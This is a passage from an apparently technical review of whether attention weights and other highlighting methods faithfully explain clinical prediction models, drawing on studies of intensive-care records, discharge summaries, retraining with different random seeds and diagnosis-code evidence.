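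None of the six methods was the raw attention weight. The study therefore supports attention only when it is multiplied by gradients, and it can't show how much of the result comes from the gradients. Hospitals that display raw attention weights can't cite the study as support for doing so.

### Raw attention on intensive-care records

In November, Yeo and colleagues did include raw attention in the study that introduced their method of explaining predictions with learned concepts. They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay longer than a week.

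Four of their five models had attention weights to test. Two were transformers with the same design, one of them pretrained to forecast measurements. The other two were HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with another kind of sequence network, and STraTS, a transformer that receives exact measurements rather than bands. In the main test, the researchers replaced each removed value with the same patient's nearest measurement of the same variable. The table gives AOPC, averaged over the three tasks and two datasets.

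| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients | Learned concepts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

Attention beat random choice on every model, so the weights carry some information about what the prediction depended on. Attention was close to integrated gradients on the first transformer and HyMaTE, but far behind on the other two models. The effects are small in absolute terms. A score of 0.053 means the model's confidence fell by about five percentage points on average.

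*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest scores any explanation could reach depend on the model, so comparing scores down a column of the table can mislead. For example, the table doesn't establish that attention is three times as faithful in the first transformer as in STraTS. Comparisons along a row are still sound.

Large differences between tasks are also lost in the averages. With the pretrained transformer on MIMIC-III, attention scored 0.036 for death (against 0.003 for random choice), 0.005 for readmission (against 0.003) and 0.002 for a long stay (against 0.001). Even in models of the same design, attention highlights would be moderately informative beside a forecast of death but nearly worthless beside a forecast of readmission.

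Attention did less well on sufficiency, which tests whether the highlighted events alone can reproduce the prediction. For predictions of death on MIMIC-III, Yeo and colleagues kept the top 10% of events and replaced the rest. The pretrained transformer lost 0.250 of its confidence with attention's top tenth, but only 0.051 with a random tenth. Attention also did worse than random choice on the first transformer and STraTS, and better only on HyMaTE. Integrated gradients did worse than random choice on three of the four models. One possible reason is that a random tenth resembles a thinner version of the whole stay, while the top tenth is a collection of extremes. The highlighted events alone usually weren't enough to reproduce the prediction, so clinicians shouldn't treat them as a summary of the evidence.

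Yeo and colleagues trained the first transformer to predict death on MIMIC-III, then applied it without retraining to MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. Attention's score barely fell, from 0.100 to 0.097, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. This stability could matter to a hospital whose patients change over the years, but the test covered only one model and one task, and both datasets came from the same hospital. Attention already led on that model before the transfer, but when the researchers trained the same design on MIMIC-IV, integrated gradients were slightly ahead, with 0.070 against 0.063.

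Yeo and colleagues were promoting a rival to both methods, so they had a reason to put more work into tuning their own. They also trained it partly to pick concepts whose removal weakens the prediction, which is close to what AOPC measures. That training can't fully explain its lead, because the same training applied directly to the hidden states, without the concepts, scored only 0.038.

The researchers had no stake in either attention or integrated gradients, so their interest in the result matters less for this comparison. They tried two reference inputs for integrated gradients and kept the one that gave better scores. But they ranked events by the size of the integrated gradients and ignored the sign. Some AOPC scores in their tables are negative, so losses and gains in confidence can cancel out. Integrated gradients might have scored higher if only the events supporting the prediction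 had been ranked at the top, which isn't possible with attention weights.

### When the missing event is itself a clue

The main objection to removal tests, which Bastings and Filippova raised about deletion, is that the output may change simply because the shortened record is unlike anything in the training data.

In medicine, the absence of a test also carries information. Doctors often measure lactate when they are worried about shock or sepsis, so deleting even a normal result could lower the predicted risk, because the record would then look like that of a patient nobody was worried about. The deletion test would be correct in showing that the model depended on the event. But a clinician who sees "lactate, normal" highlighted beside a high risk will look for meaning in the result, when the model was responding to the fact that the test had been ordered.

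Yeo and colleagues also ran their experiment with deletion and with median replacement, which keeps the medical test in the record but gives it a typical result. Comparing the versions helps separate these effects. Each cell gives AOPC for attention, integrated gradients and random choice, in that order.

| Model | Deletion | Median | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.191 / 0.112 / 0.006 | 0.085 / 0.100 / 0.022 | 0.053 / 0.060 / 0.002 |
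| Transformer, pretrained | 0.068 / 0.061 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.086 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.051 / 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.143 / 0.066 / 0.004 | 0.082 / 0.098 / 0.023 | 0.051 / 0.049 / 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.038 / 0.095 / 0.009 | 0.019 / 0.106 / 0.025 | 0.016 / 0.067 / 0.007 |

Attention does better than integrated gradients on three of the four models when the highlighted events are removed, but worse on all four when their values are replaced with medians. On STraTS, attention does worse than random choice in the median test. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by reporting only one of the two tests.

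How each ranking works probably explains much of this. Deletion suits attention because a deleted event's weight passes to the other events. Yeo and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a reference in which every variable had its median value, so the scores reflect how far each result was from typical, which is what median replacement tests. They note that a reference of zero vectors would have come closer to scoring whether the event was present.

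Each way of removing an event also creates its own kind of unrealistic record. Deletion can remove creatinine from a blood panel and leave the rest. Median replacement can give a patient with failing kidneys a typical creatinine next to a very high urea. Using the nearest value is the most realistic of the three, so Yeo and colleagues made it their main test. However, it can give low scores to variables that change slowly, such as creatinine.

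The random baseline partly addresses the objection. If missing events changed the predictions simply by being missing, then deleting the same number of random events should also change them, yet doing so moved the average by less than 0.01. However, random deletion removes events evenly across a record, while deletion by rank might remove every lactate or a whole night of readings. Another method in the same study, Dynamask, searches for the events in each patient's record whose removal changes the prediction most. On STraTS it scored 0.252 with deletion and only 0.034 with nearest values. Some patterns of missing events can evidently change that model's predictions a lot, but it is unclear whether this reflects how it handles complete records.

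*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises shortened texts and changes the model's output only for them. On the clinical-trial task, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2%. Nobody is likely to build such a detector into a hospital model, but the result shows that a high score can come entirely from the model's behaviour on shortened records that no real patient has.

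### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to let a model get used to the altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called remove-and-retrain:

1. Rank the inputs of every example in the training and test sets with the method under test.
2. Replace the top share with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
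4. Compare its accuracy on the altered test set with that of a model trained after random removal.

In their experiment with photographs, an image classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact pictures. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained on pictures with 90% missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original model had failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

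Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features. When they tested real photographs with retraining, simple gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients are therefore not a gold standard for judging attention either.

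Retraining takes computing time and produces a different model from the one being explained. The new model can use evidence that the original did not. If a faithful method highlights insulin, and the model retrained without insulin learns to use the diagnosis of diabetes instead, accuracy stays high and the method appears to have failed.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, handled such overlap by repeating the procedure in steps. They masked the top 10% of words, retrained the model, ranked the remaining words with the new model, and masked the next 10%. They applied this to recurrent networks with attention on the two discharge-summary tasks that Jain and Wallace had used. A method scores 0 if it did no better than random masking and 100 if performance immediately fell to its lowest level.

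| Method | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 66.5 | 7.6 |
| Gradient | 57.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4 | 4.9 |

Attention did best on both tasks, but its lead over gradients for diabetes and over integrated gradients for anaemia is within the statistical error. For anaemia, no method was much better than chance. Even so, these results are some of the best evidence for attention on clinical text. They also agree with the earlier finding that a few words are enough to decide the diabetes task.

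Part of attention's advantage may come from the test. Madsen and colleagues computed the gradient-based scores for the correct answer, so the choice of masked words could reveal that answer to the retrained network. If the word "insulin" is masked only in the summaries of diabetic patients, a summary that still contains it probably belongs to someone without diabetes. Madsen and colleagues point out that this leak makes a method look less faithful than it is. Attention weights aren't computed for a particular answer, so the problem should affect them less. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that retraining evaluates a type of network on a task and can't evaluate one trained model, which is what a hospital already using a model needs to do.

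A method can also score well after retraining for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps of several methods on photographs. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to be because blurring groups the removed pixels into contiguous patches. A retrained model was still 71% accurate when they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed half as one random rectangle.

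Clinical records probably have a similar weakness, because neighbouring measurements repeat one another much as neighbouring pixels do. If a method highlights six consecutive hours, removing them may change the prediction more than removing scattered random events simply because a whole episode is lost. A fairer control would remove a random block of hours, or every value of a randomly chosen variable.

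*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) offers a way to avoid retraining. Developers mask random words while they train the model, so that it learns to handle missing words. They can then mask the highlighted words and test the same model that they intend to use, and separately check that each masked text still resembles the training data. The approach was developed for language models, but it would suit patient records. Masking a laboratory value lets the model distinguish a hidden result from a test that nobody ordered. Developers could mask the value alone to measure how much the result mattered, and then delete the whole event to measure how much it mattered that someone had ordered the test.

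## Do retrained models highlight the same events?

Retrained models often highlight different events for the same patient, even when only the random seed has changed. One model's highlights are therefore poor evidence about the disease, though they may still be accurate about that model.

### Why equally accurate models can have different weights

The software draws random starting values for the network's constants, shuffles the order of the patients, and often switches off random parts of the network at each training step. A number called the random seed determines all these random choices. A large network can fit the known outcomes well with many different sets of constants.

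Overlapping information in medical records makes this easier. The table shows four invented networks and one patient, whose record contains an insulin prescription and a diagnosis of diabetes. Each hidden state depends only on its own event, and $b$ is zero.

| Network | Insulin: weight, value | Diagnosis: weight, value | Risk | Risk without insulin | Risk without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
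| A | 0.9, 2.0 | 0.1, 2.0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| B | 0.1, 2.0 | 0.9, 2.0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| C | 0.9, 2.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 88% | 55% | 90% |
| D | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 2.2 | 88% | 90% | 55% |

Networks A and B give the same risk whichever event is missing, yet A's display would highlight insulin and B's would highlight the diagnosis. Both events have a value of 2, so their weighted average is 2 whatever the weights are, and training doesn't favor one split over another. Networks C and D produce the same two displays, but C's prediction depends on insulin and D's depends on the diagnosis. A clinician who compared the displays couldn't tell whether the networks differed only in their weights, like A and B, or in what their predictions depended on, like C and D.

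### A thousand versions of one clinical model

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM from different random starting values. The networks predicted death and sorted patients into severity groups from clinical time series with many variables. For individual patients, the attention weights differed considerably across the networks. In plots of the weights, the networks did not consistently give more weight to the same pairs of feature and time, such as heart rate at a particular hour. Yadav and Subbian concluded that attention is unreliable for interpreting such models in clinical decisions.

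With this many networks, the result is unlikely to come from a few unlucky seeds. But visual inspection of feature–time pairs can't show how much of the disagreement would matter to a doctor. If one network highlights the heart rate at seven o'clock and another highlights it at eight, a doctor would learn much the same from both, even though the weights disagree. It would be more serious if one highlighted heart rate and the other platelet count. Researchers could tell these cases apart by adding up each variable's weights over neighbouring hours before comparing networks.

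Highlights are also comparable only between networks that have learned the task. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports repeated training runs of a model that predicts death in intensive care. On MIMIC, four of five runs reached an AUC of about 0.93, but the fifth reached only 0.61. In failed runs like this one, the model predicted the average outcome for everyone. One run in four also failed on each of two other databases. None failed on the database with the highest death rate, 17% of patients. Starting from the model already trained on MIMIC prevented the failures. It might also make highlights more consistent, but some of that consistency would come from the shared starting point.

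Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions for the same patient. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) warns that changing the random seed can meaningfully change a patient's predicted risk and lead to a different treatment recommendation, even in a model that performs well overall. In tests on simulated data and on GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart-attack patients, neural networks were less stable than logistic regression. If two networks give a patient risks of 20% and 40%, we have no reason to expect them to highlight the same events.

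### Ten seeds on discharge summaries

Measured differences are available for the discharge-summary tasks that Jain and Wallace had used. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained recurrent and convolutional networks on these and other texts, with ten seeds for each design. They took the fifth of the words with the largest attention weights from each network and compared the selections. They also computed the relative entropy between two networks' weights for the same text:

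$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha'_i}$$

This measure is zero when the weights are identical and grows quickly when one network gives a lot of weight to a word and the other gives it almost none.

On average, 40–60% of the words in the most important fifth differed between seeds. Two random selections of that size would differ in about 80% of their words, so the networks agreed more than they would by chance. However, a fifth of a typical diabetes summary is about 370 words, far more than a display would highlight, so this result is weak evidence of whether the networks would agree on the top ten.

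Relative entropy was unusually high on the diabetes task. Text length can't fully explain this. Longer texts leave more room for differences, but the anaemia summaries were even longer. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also found highly variable weights for patients without diabetes, who made up most of the test set. The convolutional networks also varied in accuracy, with a mean of 87.4% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so some of the disagreement was probably between better and worse networks.

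Madhyastha and Jain proposed making attention weights more consistent across retrained models by keeping a running average of the network's parameters. Their method updates the average after every batch of examples and resets the network to it at the end of each pass through the data. A second version updates the average only after unusually large changes. Both versions brought the attention weights of networks trained from different random seeds closer together, and on one dataset the relative entropy fell by about 60%.

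For diabetes, the averaging reduced the standard deviation of the convolutional network's accuracy from 2.3 to 0.3 points, but it also lowered the accuracy from 87.4% to 85.9%. Classing nobody as diabetic would be 80.2% accurate, so the network lost about a fifth of its advantage over that baseline. The recurrent network's accuracy stayed at 87.7%, while its standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 0.6 points. These results suggest that averaging is worth trying on recurrent clinical models, though it only makes the highlights more alike and doesn't test whether the predictions depend on the highlighted events.

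### Consistent weights that are nearly equal

Attention weights can also be consistent because they barely differ between inputs. This seems to have happened in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used Korean health-survey data on 33,065 people to classify who had diabetes. The networks received 127 variables per person, with no sequence of events, and placed the attention weights directly on those variables.

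Kim and colleagues compared networks with one attention layer and with twenty. They also built a version of each that modelled uncertainty by drawing the attention scores from a normal distribution instead of computing one fixed score per variable. They divided the data into ten parts and trained each design ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They then correlated the average weights from every pair of trainings and measured how concentrated the weights were with the Herfindahl index:

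$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{127} \alpha_k^2$$

The index is 1 if one variable has all the weight and 0.008 if all 127 variables have equal weight. Its inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equally weighted variables that would give the same index.

| Model | AUC | Correlation between trainings | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 | 4 |
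| Twenty attention layers | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 21 |
| One layer, with uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| Twenty layers, with uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.01 | about 100 |

The ordinary single-layer network concentrated its weight on a few variables, but those variables differed from one training to the next. The Herfindahl index can't be larger than the largest weight, so the largest weight in each training was on average at least 0.236. But when Kim and colleagues averaged each variable's weight over the ten trainings, the highest average was 0.062. A hospital that trained this network once would have seen a short, clear list of variables, but training it again would probably have produced a different list.

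The networks that modelled uncertainty had much more consistent weights, but those weights were close to equal. The main exception was how much a person walked, which had a weight of 0.05 in both designs, about six times an equal share. The next largest weight was below 0.02.

One such exception can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose walking always has a weight of 0.05, and the other 126 weights vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.001. The weights from two trainings would then correlate at about 0.93, although they agreed only on walking. The reported 0.99 suggests some further agreement, but the differences involved are too small to support a useful ranking.

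Kim and colleagues attribute the even weights to a penalty used to train these networks, which pulls the average scores towards zero and so makes the weights similar. They suggest weakening the penalty, but note that nobody has a clear criterion for choosing the setting that makes the weights most interpretable.

The study has other limits. Any two training sets shared most but not all of their people, so the low correlations reflect differences in the data as well as randomness in training. Kim and colleagues also coded missing answers as 99,999 but scaled all other values to between 0 and 1, which may have distorted the weights.

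The even weights may not occur in every model of this kind. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, had earlier added uncertainty to RETAIN in a way that leaves out this penalty on the scores. For each patient $x$, their network computes a mean and a standard deviation for every attention score and draws the score from

$$e_t \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_t(x),\ \sigma_t(x)^2\bigr)$$

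The usual functions then turn the scores into RETAIN's visit weights and variable weights. Repeated draws give a range for each contribution, and a display can show this range next to the highlight. For one intensive-care patient, the contributions of mechanical ventilation and a falling consciousness score varied little between draws, but the contribution of heart rate varied a lot.

The model's AUC for death in intensive care was 0.783, against 0.765 for ordinary RETAIN, and for sepsis it was 0.802 against 0.797. These gains are within the statistical error. Calibration, which measures how well the predicted probabilities match how often the model is right, improved more clearly. For death, the calibration error fell by about 40%. The highlights were also more plausible in a small set of records, where the model selected 87% of the features that clinicians considered meaningful, compared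 with 75% for RETAIN.

These results don't show whether a retrained network would highlight the same events, because all the draws for a patient come from one trained network. They show only how much the scores vary within that network. Training with another seed could produce a network that highlights quite different events, each with a narrow range of scores. Hospitals therefore shouldn't present such a range as the margin of error for retraining.

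### Other explanation methods are unstable too

Using an attribution method instead of attention weights does not remove the problem. Madhyastha and Jain found that gradients varied between seeds much as attention did, on the diabetes task and others. They found that LIME explanations varied too, but tested LIME only on news and film reviews.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied SHAP and integrated gradients on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They trained networks of the same design with different seeds, dropout rates or orders of the training images. To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of the two it described. If $M$ is that classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the pair is

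$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

If the explanations were identical, the classifier could only guess, and consistency would be 1. The neural networks averaged about 0.33, which means the classifier was right about five times in six. A classifier can learn to recognise a faint but regular difference in the background of the image that no doctor would notice, so this score does not mean that only a third of the highlighted regions matched. Support vector machines, an older type of model, scored 0.94. Their training has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the images should hardly matter.

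*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives a clinical example that is easier to interpret. It applies SHAP to the models in an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined), using Framingham heart study data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model and among the least important in some others. Each model learned from a different resample of the patients, so these differences come partly from the data.

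### What unstable highlights rule out

Yadav and Subbian treat inconsistent attention weights as a challenge to faithfulness, but equally accurate networks can depend on different events, so their weights can differ and still be faithful. In the invented example, C and D highlight different events, and each display correctly shows the events its network depends on. The same may have been true of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks.

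Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. For example, creatinine and blood urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so one good model may depend more on creatinine and an equally good one more on urea. A faithful ranking must put creatinine above urea for one model and below it for the other, so it can't be the same for both.

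The theorem concerns a feature's importance to a whole model, but the argument requires only two models with opposite rankings and also applies to the events in one patient's record. A perfectly faithful display would therefore change after retraining whenever the new network depended on different events. A display can also be stable without being faithful, as it would be if it always highlighted the latest visit regardless of which events the network used.

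Unstable highlights are a reason to doubt claims about the disease that rest on them, because the causes of a patient's heart failure don't change when a developer changes the seed. If one network highlights valve disease and an equally accurate one highlights the anticoagulant, a doctor can't conclude from either display that one matters medically and the other doesn't. In the Framingham example, someone who had only one of the less favourable models might have wrongly concluded that blood pressure hardly matters to the heart.

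Drawing conclusions from the absence of a highlight is especially risky. The network may have used another event that carries the same information, or its attention weights may have been higher on other events by chance. When a hospital updates its model, a patient's predicted risk could also stay the same while the reasons shown on the screen change.

Averaging over many models can make a ranking more stable. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP scores, which reduced the share of reversed rankings to below 1%. However, interchangeable features then come out as ties, so the ranking no longer shows which of them a particular model used. The averaged ranking is a reasonable summary of what models of that design tend to use, but it explains an individual prediction only if the hospital also averages the models' outputs. Shapley values suit this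 arrangement because the values for an averaged output are the average of the models' own values. This is not true of attention weights, because each network multiplies its weights by different hidden states.

### An experiment to separate the two cases

Researchers could find out whether retrained networks resemble A and B or C and D by removing each network's highlighted events from the input of the other:

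1. Train many networks on the same patients, changing only the seed. Mask random events during training.
2. Discard networks that failed to learn. For each patient, compare only networks that predict nearly the same risk.
3. Find the events that one network highlights and the other doesn't.
4. Remove each network's distinctive events from the record and run both networks again. Let $D_{ij}$ be the fall in network $i$'s logit when the events highlighted only by network $j$ are missing.
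5. Repeat the procedure with the same number of random events as a baseline.

If the highlights are accurate, removing a network's own highlighted events should change its prediction more than removing the other network's, so $D_{ii}$ should be larger than $D_{ij}$. This is true of networks C and D. Removing insulin lowers C's logit by 1.8, while removing the diagnosis raises it by 0.2, and the reverse is true for D. If $D_{ii}$ and $D_{ij}$ are about equal, the networks highlight different events but their predictions don't differ in which of those events they depend on. This happens with A and B, where all the changes are zero. Researchers then need to remove both lists together to find out whether the events are interchangeable or irrelevant. For A and B, removing insulin and the diagnosis together lowers each logit by 2, so the two events are interchangeable.

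*CVTA* reports part of this test. Setting the three largest attention weights to zero raised its model's mean squared error by 0.0417 on PhysioNet, a collection of intensive-care records, whereas removing the three smallest had almost no effect. That comparison used a single trained model. Repeating it on networks trained with different seeds, and also removing each network's top three variables from the others, would show whether the networks depend on different variables. Removing the variables from the input would be a better test than setting their attention weights to zero.

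The existing evidence on real records is mixed. Both the attention weights and the gradients varied between random seeds, which suggests that the networks did depend on different words. But the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so chance differences in the weights could make the gradients differ too.

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because researchers can decide which inputs determine the answer. *Is Attention Interpretation?* uses unordered sets in which only certain items determine the correct label, so a model has to use those items to classify the sets accurately. Attention often reflected how important the items were, but in some highly accurate models it did not. Those models resemble A and B more than C and D, and nobody could have told from their accuracy that their highlights were wrong.

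## What do highlights tell clinicians about the patient?

Highlights often fall on events that a doctor would consider relevant, which can help someone navigate a long record. But this overlap doesn't show that the model used those events, and even when a highlight correctly marks an event the model used, it doesn't show what caused the illness or what would treat it.

### Agreement with known risk factors

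Researchers often check attention weights against established risk factors or an ordinary statistical model. Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues did both in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models* (2021), using data from 10,616 intensive-care patients with cardiovascular disease in MIMIC-III. Their LSTM used 48 variables from the first ten hours of the stay to predict death within the next seven days. At each hour, an attention layer divided its weight among the variables. The researchers ranked the variables by averaging each patient's weights over the ten hours and taking the median across patients.

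The ten highest-ranked variables included two drugs that raise blood pressure, two blood markers of kidney function, age, male sex, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. Gandin and colleagues found all ten consistent with clinical experience. They also fitted a logistic regression and compared the size of its coefficients with the attention weights of one of their ten trained networks. The correlation was 0.611, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.395 to 0.763.

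The correlation of 0.611, which they call "quite strong", means that one measure accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. The two models were also trained on the same patients, so they could agree because both learned the same misleading pattern. The regression predicted death almost as well as the network, with an AUC of 0.779 against 0.790, and the signs of its coefficients show whether each variable raises or lowers the predicted risk.

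Gandin and colleagues also displayed the weights for two patients with heart failure, one of whom survived. Oxygen saturation had the most weight for both. The survivor's saturation was very low only in the first hour, while the other patient's did not improve. The researchers used this difference to explain the two outcomes, but they found it in the measurements, not the weights. A clinician who saw only "oxygen saturation" highlighted could not have told which patient was recovering.

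Kim and colleagues, whose diabetes networks gave inconsistent weights after retraining, also tested whether an obvious predictor would receive a high weight. They included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, but it was not among the six variables with the highest average weight in any of their four designs. The variables that did rank in the top six included walking, influenza vaccination, home ownership and receipt of a basic living allowance.

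Conventional tests ranked age first, fasting glucose second and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) third. None of the four designs ranked any of these in its top six. Across all the variables, Kim and colleagues found no significant association between attention weights and conventional effect sizes.

The weights probably failed to show some of the most important evidence, because the networks classified diabetes very accurately and it is hard to see how they could have done so from walking, vaccination and housing. The mismatch with the conventional tests doesn't prove this on its own. Those tests assess one variable at a time, and fasting glucose may add little to a prediction when a network already has HbA1c. However, HbA1c was also missing from the top lists.

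The conventional ranking is also an imperfect standard. Its top six variables included two survey weights, which correct for how the survey sampled the population. Kim and colleagues suggest that such variables are related to diabetes only by chance. However, the survey weights differed between people with and without diabetes by about half a standard deviation, which is far too much for chance in a sample of 33,065. Survey weights often depend on age, which could explain the difference.

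### Better prediction without more plausible weights

In *Use of Attention Maps to Enrich Discriminability in Deep Learning Prediction Models*, Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the most accurate model also had the most sensible highlights. They used the primary-care records of 500,000 people in Catalonia aged 65 or over, combined each person's data into yearly summaries of about 250 features, and predicted death within a year. Their networks ranged from one without attention to a hierarchical design that weighted every feature within each year and then weighted the years.

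The network without attention predicted best overall. The best hierarchical network scored 8.7% lower on average across the accuracy measures, mainly because it was worse at recognising people who would survive. But a family doctor on the research team judged the hierarchical attention maps more informative and realistic. Even among the hierarchical networks, the best predictor spread its weight across the years in a clinically implausible way. The most plausible map came from another version, which emphasised chronic diagnoses, frailty and hospital admissions.

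One doctor's opinion is weak evidence, especially when the doctor belongs to the research team, and the researchers did not tune each network separately. The doctor's reasoning is still useful. Death in frail older people often follows an abrupt change, so a plausible map should give more weight to recent years. The simpler networks weighted all years about equally, but they had a recurrent layer beneath the attention, so they could still have depended mostly on the latest year.

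Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues recommend checking both accuracy and interpretability before calling a new model better. This is reasonable if interpretability includes a test of faithfulness. If it means only that doctors like the highlights, a hospital could choose a less accurate model whose highlights look better but are no more closely connected to its output.

### Highlighted text as evidence for a diagnosis code

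Hospitals assign standard codes to each stay for billing and statistics, and a model can suggest these codes from the discharge summary. Highlights are easier to judge here than in predictions of death, because the evidence for a code is usually already in the text. A person can mark the words that justify a code, and researchers can compare those words with the highlights.

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a convolutional network called CAML that computes a separate set of attention weights for each code. For each of 100 predicted codes, they extracted the four-word phrase with the highest attention weight, plus five words on either side. One physician compared these extracts with those from three other methods, without knowing which method produced each one. The table shows how many of the 100 extracts he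 considered informative or highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

According to the abstract, this shows that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". The physician approved 68 of the 100 extracts, or fewer if some were counted as both informative and highly informative. For one patient coded with systolic heart failure, attention chose a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which he did not mark as informative. Logistic regression chose a passage containing "systolic dysfunction", which he marked as highly informative.

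The method in the second row of the table selects the phrase most similar to the code's official description. It doesn't use the network, so its extracts can't explain how the network reached its prediction. Yet the physician approved about as many of them as of the attention extracts. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that they gave this method an advantage by leaving out cases where it found no match, about 12% of the test set. Even so, the result shows that a method can produce plausible highlights without using any information about the model.

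*MDACE* (2023) gave later researchers a larger set of human judgements. It is a collection of hospital records in which professional coders marked the text supporting each code. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) used 61 of its discharge summaries to test a transformer with an attention layer for each code. They trained ten versions in the ordinary way and another ten that also learned to match their attention weights to the marked evidence. The table gives the average F1 for overlap with the human marks, as a percentage.

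| Highlighting method | Ordinary training | Attention trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| Attention × input × gradient | 41.5 | 43.0 |

Training on the human marks made the attention highlights more plausible but hardly changed the gradient-based ones. If the model had learned to use better evidence, the gradient-based highlights should have improved too. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights and did little to change the model's underlying logic. The evidence is indirect, because gradients have faults too. But a developer who saw only the rise from 36.6 to 42.2 could easily conclude that the model now reasoned more like a professional coder.

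In the ordinary models, attention often gave large weights to punctuation and formatting symbols, which made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Models with more of these symbols among their five most heavily weighted tokens had highlights that matched the human marks less closely and did worse in removal tests. Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, and that the positions vary between training runs. Ignoring such tokens raised the F1 for attention from 36.5 to 40.2, so hiding them would improve the display, but it would still not show which words informed the encoder's output at each position.

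### How much human agreement can establish

A highlight can be good even if it overlaps little with human marks. For example, if coders mark only the first mention of high blood pressure, a highlight on a later mention counts as an error. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared two teams of professional coders who had worked on some of the same notes. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code and the other marked all the evidence, so the second team's marks should have included all of the first's. They did for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned.

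The results look much better with a more lenient measure. The best model that Beckh and colleagues tested highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were rare. They argue that it is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the text. However, this model had learned from human marks, and its highlights came from attention multiplied by gradients. The comparison also included codes that the model had failed to assign, so a highlight could match the human evidence for a diagnosis that the model had not predicted.

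Newer systems can write out their evidence. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), a language model quotes the text that supports each code it suggests. More than 98% of its quotations appear word for word in the record, and 74.5% overlap with the human marks. The quotations are easy to check, but the overlap doesn't show that the model chose the code because of the quoted words. *WeNLEX* (2026), on chest X-rays, likewise argues that written explanations learned from human examples reflect the annotators' reasoning and not the model's.

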